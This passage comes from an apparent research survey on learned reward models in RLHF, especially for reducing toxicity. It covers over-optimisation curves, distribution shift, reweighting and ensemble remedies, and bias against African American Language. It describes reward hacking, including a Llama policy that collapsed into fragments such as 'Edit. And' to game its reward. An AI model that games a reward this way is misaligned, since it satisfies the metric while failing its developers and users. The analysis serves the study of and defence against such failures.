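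They also fine-tuned the same model by PPO with 17 of the rewards. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on similar prompts to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
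| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from these 17 runs, is 0.72. Without the three rewards trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. A benchmark can therefore seem to predict RLHF results well just because the comparison includes some very poor rewards.

The correlation becomes negative mainly because the highest-scoring rewards came from a different lineage, meaning a different branch of fine-tuned models. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but different organisations fine-tuned them. The Llama reward with a benchmark score of 72.9 was the best of the 17 at best-of-N, but with PPO it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

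The training data do not explain this gap. Two reward models, one from each branch, were trained on the same preference data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Llama version scored 69.4 on the benchmark and the Tulu version 60.0, but the policy trained with the Llama version reached 56.4 and the one trained with the Tulu version reached 59.5.

The reason lineage matters is less clear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rate text from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do, but they did not show that this causes the poor PPO results. The scale of the rewards might also differ between branches. The researchers reran PPO using the poorly performing rewards with a KL penalty about a third weaker, and the gap remained, but a larger difference in scale could still contribute.

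Within the nine well-matched rewards, the correlation is −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few runs. Once a reward was good enough, a higher score brought no visible benefit. Toxicity results were similar for the smaller Pythia model, where a learned reward with 75% accuracy worked at least as well as a classifier with 83%.

A reward model does not seem to need to come from the same family as the language model to reduce its toxicity. In the failure-aware experiment, SmolLM2 reached a toxicity rate of about 4% when trained with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a model from an unrelated family. Toxic wording may be easier to recognise across model families than the many qualities that make an answer good.

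A high safety score on this benchmark is also weak evidence that a reward model detects insults, because the safety prompts mainly test refusals. For example, when a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, the correct choice is the refusal.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models whose accuracies were almost identical.

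| Accuracy test | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Qwen3-8B was trained by PPO twice with the same settings, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved its average score on eight tests of reasoning, programming and general assistance from 53.9 to 59.1. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same kinds of tests.

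To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the reward models generated for their choices. In one illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The better response is sympathetic and the worse one is clinical. A reward model can choose the sympathetic response for its bullet points, and a policy trained on such a reward may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

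When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reason did not match the reference explanation 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark. For Qwen3-14B, the range was 20% to 40%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators in a check of 53 examples.

The same study found that training can make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy trained with it. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter reward model only for correct choices raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its policy's average score fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. When the reward model also had to give the right reason, its accuracy was 89.8% and its policy's average score was 59.7.

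Lai and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's final score. The correlation is 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity, the share of pairs on which both the choice and the reason are right. These figures depend heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore predicted the final score fairly well for most of the reward models, but it did not predict that RRM-32B would fail badly.

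A toxicity reward can fail in the same way. The one in the earlier example ranked every training pair correctly by penalising only swearwords. A linear head produces no written reasons to check, so researchers have to rely on tests such as adding an insult to a harmless text.

### Is accuracy useless, insufficient or measured on the wrong texts?

The evidence shows that accuracy has some use. Malik and colleagues' least accurate reward lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and the failed toxicity reward, which had 50% accuracy, made its policy more toxic. Accuracy is also a good guide for best-of-N. Rejecting rewards with low accuracy is worthwhile because it takes little compute compared with a training run.

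The best-supported claim is that accuracy alone is not enough. Wen, Malik, Lai and their colleagues all found that rewards with similar accuracy can train clearly different policies, so the claim does not depend on Chen and colleagues' single-seed result. *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's 2025 report on its reasoning models, found that larger reward models trained better policies, but those with higher benchmark scores did not always. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy improved its score largely by writing longer answers.

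None of this shows that accuracy itself does harm. A more accurate reward can train a worse policy because it also differs in scale, lineage or the kind of mistakes it makes. Showing that accuracy is the cause would require an experiment that holds these fixed and repeats each run.

Part of the problem is that accuracy is measured on the wrong texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that fine-tuning changes the texts the reward has to score, so good predictions on the original texts guarantee little about the new ones. Wen and colleagues' results with reworded prompts support this explanation, as do the poor results Malik and colleagues got from rewards trained on different prompts.

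But testing rewards on better-matched texts does not solve the problem. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, testing them on the starting policy's responses made little difference. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 rewards each and measured the rewards' accuracy on examples from the training set. Even so, the correlation between accuracy and the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4.

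The choice of test texts could matter more for toxicity, because researchers often test a reward on Wikipedia comments and then use it to score continuations of sentences from web pages. A test closer to this use would use pairs of continuations sampled from the policy before and during fine-tuning, including many pairs with one mildly toxic text and one harmless text.

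## What happens when training moves the model beyond what the reward has learned?

Researchers usually measure a reward's accuracy on texts from before fine-tuning, but PPO applies the reward to what the policy writes during fine-tuning. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the texts the reward was trained on, which is called distribution shift. If the shift goes far enough, it causes over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the ground-truth reward of the same outputs levels off and then falls.

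Suppose a toxicity dataset contains only ordinary sentences, some polite and some abusive. A reward fitted to them also scores a fragment such as "Mcument?)", but nothing in the data determines what that score should be. If the score is high, PPO will reinforce the fragment as soon as the policy happens to generate it.

### A reward that is accurate only near the start

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a simple setting, where the policy picks a point in a square instead of writing text. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square. The learned reward is a neural network with four hidden units, too few to reproduce all the bumps. It is trained on pairs of points drawn from the starting policy, a bell curve around the centre of the square.

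At first, the network accurately ranks pairs of points from the policy. As PPO shifts the policy towards high-scoring points, the network's accuracy on pairs from the current policy drops quickly. The true reward rises for a while and then falls, even though PPO is still optimizing the learned reward.

More pairs from the starting policy would not solve this. Its outputs already cover most of the square, but a network this small cannot fit the reward accurately everywhere, and it fits best where the examples are densest. For any reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's outputs is generally not the best fit to a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited data. The linear heads in most of the toxicity experiments are very restricted models, so they should be vulnerable to this problem.

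### Reweighting the old pairs

The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward on the same pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. A text's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and a pair's weight is the product of its two texts' weights.

In the first example about the new neighbour, training on the learned reward raised the probability of the remark about bees from 50% to 77%, left the sneer about children at around 20%, and cut the insult about parking from 30% to 2%. The pair comparing the bee remark with the sneer now has a weight of about 1.6, while the pair comparing it with the parking insult has a weight of about 0.1. Retraining therefore concentrates on distinguishing the sneer from the bee remark, which the policy still needs to learn.

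In the square, retraining after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while standard PPO stagnated. The method needs no new labels, but it can only reweight existing pairs, so the reward cannot learn about fragments if no pair contains one.

Ackermann and colleagues then tried the method on language models that summarise Reddit posts or answer short requests. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the ground truth, both to label the training pairs and to measure how often the final outputs beat reference answers.

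| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Requests, Pythia-1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three rounds beat standard training in every row, although only the first row averages several runs. The result also held when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the ground-truth reward model as both labeller and judge, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%.

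It is much less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weights of whole texts can differ by enormous factors, and a few pairs would dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of 10¹⁰⁰ into 1.26, so they retrained the rewards on almost equally weighted pairs.

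After each round, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the KL penalty in this way raised it to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for two rounds of the full method and 71.7% for three. This change seems to account for about two-thirds of the improvement from three rounds. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method.

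### Over-optimisation curves

Three years earlier, Gao and colleagues had measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the choices of a "gold" model with 6 billion, then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the learned rewards, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas described the gain in gold reward:

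PPO: gain = d × (G − L × ln d)

best-of-N: gain = d × (G − L × d)

G and L are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. G sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and L how soon it turns down. With invented values of G = 0.6 and L = 0.2, the PPO formula gives this curve:

| KL divergence | 4 | 16 | 55 | 144 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 0.92 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 0 |

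The gain peaks at d = exp(G/L − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(G/L). For any values of G and L, PPO has therefore lost all its gains when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had about the same G for PPO but a smaller L. In the example, lowering L from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL of 55 to 403 and double its height. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

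Random errors alone do not easily explain the downturn. In Wen and colleagues' calculation, where the errors are purely random, part of every gain is noise, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the downturn to texts outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in those pairs.

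Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

### How far can a given amount of data take the policy?

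Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL of 5.3, and going further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons support a KL of 7.6, which raises the largest possible gain by only 20%.

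The proof assumes that a comparison between texts gives no information about other texts, whereas real reward models generalise to new texts. Even so, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These experiments used best-of-N or directly reweighted the starting policy's outputs. PPO needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues had found, so 5.3 is not a sensible limit for a PPO run. The result is more useful for showing that collecting more of the same kind of data brings quickly diminishing returns.

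### Repeated rounds with fresh preferences

An alternative is to collect preferences on the policy's current outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using Pythia-410M as the policy, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the ground-truth model chose between the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO again.

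In the first round, the ground-truth reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below the starting policy's. By the fourth round, none of the versions that restarted PPO from the original model each time showed this collapse. One of them trained its reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, so changing which texts were compared helped even without adding more comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best.

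The improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds adds L × d × ln k to the gain, so a second round adds 0.69 × L × d, a third adds 0.41 × L × d and a fourth adds 0.29 × L × d.

Their calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The policy was already over-optimised after the first round, and it did not recover when training continued from there. Its average ground-truth reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model cannot easily repair a policy whose outputs have lost their variety, because PPO can only reinforce texts that the policy still generates.

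### "Edit. And": reward hacking in detoxification

The clearest toxicity example comes from Bou and colleagues, who detoxified Llama-3.2-1B with a toxicity classifier. They then used their Bayesian method to infer the reward from preference pairs, split into five equal batches, one per round. They fine-tuned the original model on the reward from each round and measured the share of toxic continuations for a fixed set of high-risk prompts.

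When the policy was trained with the reward from the first batch, its published continuations had turned into fragments by checkpoint 40. At checkpoint 100, it continued one prompt with only "Edit. And" and another with only "Mcument?)". Training was unstable, and toxicity ended higher than with the later rewards.

The rewards from rounds two to five did not cause this. Policies trained on them wrote fluent sentences, and their toxicity, averaged over five runs, fell about as far as with the classifier itself. When Bou and colleagues trained six small models with the classifier as the reward, most ended with at most 2% toxic continuations.

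The paper describes the fragments as a way of suppressing toxic words, which is hard to reconcile with the higher final toxicity. The published fragments contain no abuse. The policy may still have written insults for other prompts, or the classifier may have given some fragments high toxicity scores. The paper prints this policy's continuations for only two prompts, too few to tell.

Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for the failure, because the reward was learned from fluent texts, which provide little evidence about how to score fragments. Suppose a reward has one weight for insults and one for how broken a text is, and brokenness ranges from 0 to 1 in the training texts. By chance, the preferred texts are slightly more broken, so the fitted weight on brokenness is +0.3. This weight changes the reward difference within any training pair by at most 0.3, so it hardly affects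 accuracy. But it adds 6 points to the reward for a fragment with a brokenness of 20, and PPO will favour that fragment over any ordinary sentence. This example is invented, and Bou and colleagues did not identify which features raised the fragments' reward.

They attribute the failure to non-identifiability, because many different rewards still fitted the pairs after one batch. That explanation is compatible with distribution shift, since those rewards would disagree most about unusual texts. A simpler description is that the first reward had too little data. It learned from a fifth of the pairs, and the second learned from two-fifths.

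The later batches contained more pairs from the same two models and no outputs from the policy that had gone wrong, so the improvement did not come from fresh preferences. Aouad and colleagues' rule would predict only a small benefit from doubling the data, but the output went from fragments to fluent text. This looks more like crossing a threshold, like the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they learned much.

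### Did an accurate reward cause the fragments?

In a separate experiment, Bou and colleagues compared a reward learned in a single round with one learned in five.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| F1 on single texts | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant (lower means a narrower posterior) | −196 | −897 |
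| Uncertainty due to the reward weights, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

If the single-round reward were the one behind "Edit. And", this table and the fine-tuning result would together show that two rewards with nearly equal pairwise accuracy trained a broken policy and a good one. That would be the best evidence in this field that accuracy can fail to reveal a disastrous reward.

The paper does not say that the single-round reward in the table is the first reward in the five-batch sequence, and it reports no PPO run with the single-round reward. There is some evidence that the two differ. Pairwise accuracy rose over the five rounds, so the first reward should have been less accurate than the last, but in the table the single-round reward is slightly more accurate. "Single round" may mean one fit to all the pairs instead of to the first fifth.

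If so, the reward that failed may have been noticeably less accurate, and an ordinary test might have caught it. Fine-tuning the model on the single-round reward in the table would show whether a wide posterior is dangerous when accuracy is good.

The paper's Brier score of 0.053 for the five-round reward also needs an explanation, because it is too low for a reward that ranks 24.8% of pairs wrongly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Each wrongly ranked pair has a squared difference of at least 0.25, because the reward gave the correct outcome a probability below one half, so the score must be at least 0.062. The paper must have used different outcomes for the Brier score and the ranking accuracy, perhaps the classifier's probabilities for one and its choices for the other. Until that is clear, the low score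 is poor evidence that the reward's probabilities match how often it is right.

### KL penalties

Bou and colleagues used a KL penalty, as PPO experiments on toxicity routinely do, but it did not prevent the fragments. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward's mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

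A KL penalty is still useful when several outputs have nearly equal rewards. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a tiny change in the reward can then completely change the ideal policy. For example, if two continuations score 1.00 and 1.01, a policy that only maximises the reward always writes the second. If the second score falls by 0.02, the policy always writes the first. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and two continuations that were equally likely at the start, the probability of each stays within half a percentage point of 50% in both cases. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied output, also makes the ideal policy change smoothly, though the policy earns somewhat less reward.

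The KL divergence is only a rough warning sign. When Bou and colleagues trained Pythia-70M with the toxicity classifier as the reward, its KL divergence from the starting model was unusually high, but they read its outputs and found them coherent. None of the studies discussed here trained on a learned toxicity reward and varied only the strength of the KL penalty.

### Fresh labels

Repeated rounds of retraining the reward on the policy's new outputs have the strongest support outside toxicity. None of the studies discussed here retrained a toxicity reward this way, but it would be easy to test because a classifier can label thousands of new outputs in minutes, including any fragments. Researchers who already have the classifier can use it directly as the reward, so the experiment would mainly show how much human labelling a real project would need.

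An auditor inferring a reward from a finished model has a harder problem, because that model and its base version may never write the strange texts that a new policy produces. More samples from the two models can make the reward more precise on ordinary text, as the later batches seem to have done for Llama, but may leave it untested on fragments.

### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to lower the reward for texts the reward model is uncertain about. Suppose a fragment has an expected reward of 6 with a standard deviation of 8, while a harmless sentence has one of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves −2 for the fragment and 1.5 for the sentence, so PPO no longer favours the fragment.

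Bou and colleagues have the necessary estimates because their method produces a distribution over rewards. To test these estimates, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The variance of the reward separated these from normal outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and about 0.56 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score.

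They also report a correlation of 0.989 between a text's reward variance and its distance from the training texts, but this follows almost directly from the method. With a linear reward and an independent normal distribution for each weight, the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features. The features are centred on the training texts, so this sum is itself a measure of distance from them. The variance can therefore be used to identify unusual texts, but it doesn't show whether the reward is wrong about them.

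Bou and colleagues fine-tuned with only the average reward, ignoring the variance, so their toxicity results do not test an uncertainty penalty. A simple experiment would be to repeat the failed run with the standard deviation subtracted from the average reward.

### Ensembles and repairs

Several reward models can also provide a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training a policy conservatively on a group of them, for instance by using the lowest score. A fragment then earns a high reward only if every model scores it highly, which is less likely if the models make different mistakes.

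In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both performed nearly as well as pooling all the data. The only evidence on toxicity discussed here comes from Wehner and Fritz, who found that averaging ten probes was no better than using one. Their experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the probes did not score outputs from the policy as it changed.

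Beigi and colleagues try to repair the reward after the policy has exploited it. They break a reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text by a small number of active features. They then look for features that add far more reward on known examples of hacking than on ordinary text, and remove or penalise any they find before fine-tuning again. The method identified hacked outputs with over 90% precision and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

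Their tests covered artificial over-optimisation, excessive length and needless refusals, but not toxicity. The method also requires examples of the hack it is meant to remove. The broken continuations from Llama-3.2-1B could serve as those examples. A clear test of the repaired reward would be whether a new policy trained on it writes sentences and still avoids insults.

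## What does a lower toxicity score leave out?

A learned reward that matched the toxicity classifier on every text would also reproduce its mistakes. One such mistake is giving a high score to harmless text that mentions a group such as gay people or Muslims, a bias that Faal and colleagues tried to correct. Classifiers also give overly high scores to text in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, also called African-American English.

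Fine-tuning on a false positive like this changes what the model writes. Suppose a policy is equally likely to continue "My new neighbour turned out to be" with "a retired nurse who keeps bees" or "a gay man who keeps bees". Both are harmless, but the classifier's mistake lowers the reward for the second by 1 point. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the ideal policy writes the second continuation only 12% of the time, and with a strength of 0.2, less than 1%. The policy avoids a topic, and a judge with the same bias would count the change as a fall in toxicity.

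*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the classifier's mistakes to two problems with the labelled comments. Raters who don't know African American Language (AAL) misjudge it as toxic. Also, because much online abuse targets minorities, the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments, so a classifier learns to treat the names as a sign of toxicity.

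Rewards learned from general preferences may have the same problem. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as responses to a prompt about the "greatest thing ever". "Freedom" and "love" were among the top answers, but two reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". These words probably scored low because they are common in the rejected answers of preference datasets. A single word is a strange answer to any prompt, though, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would score a whole sentence.

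### Lost topics and dialects

Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that detoxification can make a model worse at handling minority language. They detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways: training it further on non-toxic comments, steering it with a toxicity classifier (PPLM), steering it with a second language model (GeDi), and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments, as some toxicity rewards do, but none used reinforcement learning.

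They then used each model's perplexity to measure how well it predicted real, harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority group.

The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times higher on AAL tweets than on mainstream versions of the same tweets. Strong GeDi steering widened the gap to almost 400 times. This is an extreme case, since GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite and the main experiments used a hundredth of that strength.

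Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the continuations less toxic for every method, but less fluent for every method except further training. More than 80% of them thought GeDi's continuations strayed further from the topic. Quality was consistently worse for AAL prompts, where the crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often as for mainstream prompts.

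*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, from the same year, found similar losses in models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on web pages after those with high Perspective scores were removed. A model trained on unfiltered pages predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered pages were worse on the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Filtering also worsened predictions more for AAL tweets than for tweets in mainstream English.

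This damage can raise predictive loss noticeably, but it can also leave the loss almost unchanged. Suppose a filter discards 99 of every 100 texts that a model writes about actresses. Each such text is then at least a hundredth as likely as before, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most ln(100)/n, or 0.046 for 100 tokens. By comparison, replacing the 1.4-billion-parameter model with one of 417 million parameters raised the loss by 0.25.

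By the same arithmetic, if a fine-tuned policy made every text on some topic 100 times rarer, its loss would hardly change. But anyone who counted how often the topic appeared in its outputs would notice the drop immediately.

### Human ratings against automatic scores

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. For each model, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, with high-scoring ones oversampled. For strongly detoxified models, raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

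As a policy's outputs become less toxic, false positives make up a larger share of the flagged text, even if the judge gets no worse. Suppose again that the judge flags 80% of toxic outputs and 2% of harmless ones. When 20% of the policy's outputs are toxic, only 9% of the flagged ones are false positives. When 1% are toxic, false positives make up 71%. A policy that keeps lowering its score from there is mostly learning to avoid harmless text that the judge wrongly flags.

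Before that point, though, optimizing an imperfect score can still reduce toxicity as people judge it. In the same study, human toxicity ratings fell as Perspective scores fell, and the order of the detoxification methods was mostly the same on both measures. Crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' experiment agreed that all four methods reduced toxicity, and human judges also rated Quark's outputs as less toxic than GPT-2's.

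The improvement extended to AAL prompts. The table compares the unfiltered model with the most strictly filtered one when both continued tweets.

| Model and dialect of prompts | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 (Perspective) | Average human toxicity rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, AAL | 72% | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered, mainstream English | 59% | 0.10 |
| Filtered, AAL | 22% | 0.02 |
| Filtered, mainstream English | 14% | 0.04 |

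Perspective scored continuations of AAL prompts as more toxic before and after filtering, while human raters saw about the same amount of toxicity for both dialects. The study presents this as a sign of the classifier's bias. That is plausible, but each human average comes from only 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the raters could easily have missed a real gap of several percentage points. The Perspective and human results also use different measures.

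A developer can check whether a score is still useful by having people label about 100 flagged outputs from the current policy. If most are harmless, further training against the same classifier will do little good, and the developer needs new labels that correct its mistakes.

### Reward models and African American Language

The 2021 experiments used small models and older methods. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models that had done well on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Malik and colleagues built. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL using automatic rules for grammar and spelling, and checked whether each reward model still picked the preferred answer.

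Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but after the translation it scored the answer that gave a PIN higher.

The drop in accuracy could make training less effective for AAL speakers, but it doesn't show that the reward models give AAL lower scores. To test that, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the same answer in AAL and in mainstream English. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation).

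This result did not hold for human-written text. The researchers used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, each with an AAL original and a human translation into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

Either test could be misleading. AAL speakers rated the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd text instead of the dialect. The human-written pairs sound natural, but they are tweets without a prompt, unlike the text these models learned to score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better supported than a general preference against AAL.

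The comparison closest to PPO scored mainstream English and AAL answers to AAL prompts. Every model scored the mainstream answers higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. PPO would therefore steer a policy towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAL. This result again depends on the automatic translations, and Mire and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy to confirm that PPO has this effect. What users want is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

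### Rare threats

An average over all toxic text mostly reflects the common types of toxicity. Patel and colleagues' counts for the 10,000 Jigsaw comments show how the standard and failure-aware rewards did on each type. The Detoxify classifier assigned the types, and one comment can belong to several.

| Type | Both rewards right | Only failure-aware right | Only standard right | Missed by failure-aware, at least | Missed by standard, at least |
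|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 4,382 | 496 | 89 | 2% | 10% |
| Insult | 2,528 | 403 | 155 | 5% | 13% |
| Identity attack | 250 | 41 | 18 | 6% | 13% |
| Threat | 108 | 31 | 24 | 15% | 19% |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts. They are minimum values because the counts leave out the comments that both rewards got wrong.

The failure-aware reward missed at least 15% of threats but possibly as few as 2% of obscene comments. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 8.1% across the four types, but obscene comments and insults make up 94% of the comments in the table, so threats have almost no effect on a pooled average. Among the threats that at least one reward got right, the gain was only 4%. The failure-aware reward's seven-comment advantage on threats could easily be due to chance.

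One reason is that threats were rare in the rewards' training text. In a sample of 1,000 training texts, at least one reward correctly classified 543 obscene texts but only 32 threats. Threats also seem to have less in common with the other types of toxicity. When Patel and colleagues trained rewards on a single type and tested them on the rest, threats were the most distinct, so training a reward on insults won't reliably teach it to recognize threats.

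A toxicity rate gives a threat the same weight as a swearword, although one threat can do far more harm. Suppose 9.8% of a policy's outputs are obscene and another 0.2% are threats. Training that removes nine-tenths of the obscenity and none of the threats lowers the toxicity rate from 10% to about 1.2%, but a million outputs would still contain 2,000 threats.

Researchers can report a separate rate for each type of toxicity, but rare types need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in threats from 0.2% to 0.1% of outputs, they would need about 23,500 independent outputs per model. Testing on prompts that often lead to threats would require fewer outputs, but the result would apply only to such prompts.

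### Fluency, diversity and relevance

Training a model to lower its toxicity score can also make its writing worse, most obviously when reward hacking reduces it to fragments. Researchers usually check for such damage by measuring perplexity, which detects broken text but can improve when the writing becomes repetitive.

This happened in the *UniDetox* experiments (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025). The method first fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on hate speech to make a toxic model. It then generates text that is likely under the original GPT-2 but unlikely under the toxic model, and fine-tunes other models on that text. The table shows the effect on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using the stronger of two training settings. The perplexity of the outputs was computed with another language model, Llama-2-7B.

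| Model | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 78% → 28% | 17.3 → 10.6 | 0.41 → 0.27 |
| Falcon-7B | 60% → 33% | 10.7 → 7.9 | 0.43 → 0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% → 29% | 8.6 → 7.7 | 0.42 → 0.24 |

All three models improved on both toxicity and perplexity, but the last column shows that their 25 continuations of a prompt became much more alike. With the weaker setting, Llama-2 kept most of its variety (0.39), but the chance of a toxic continuation fell only to 55%.

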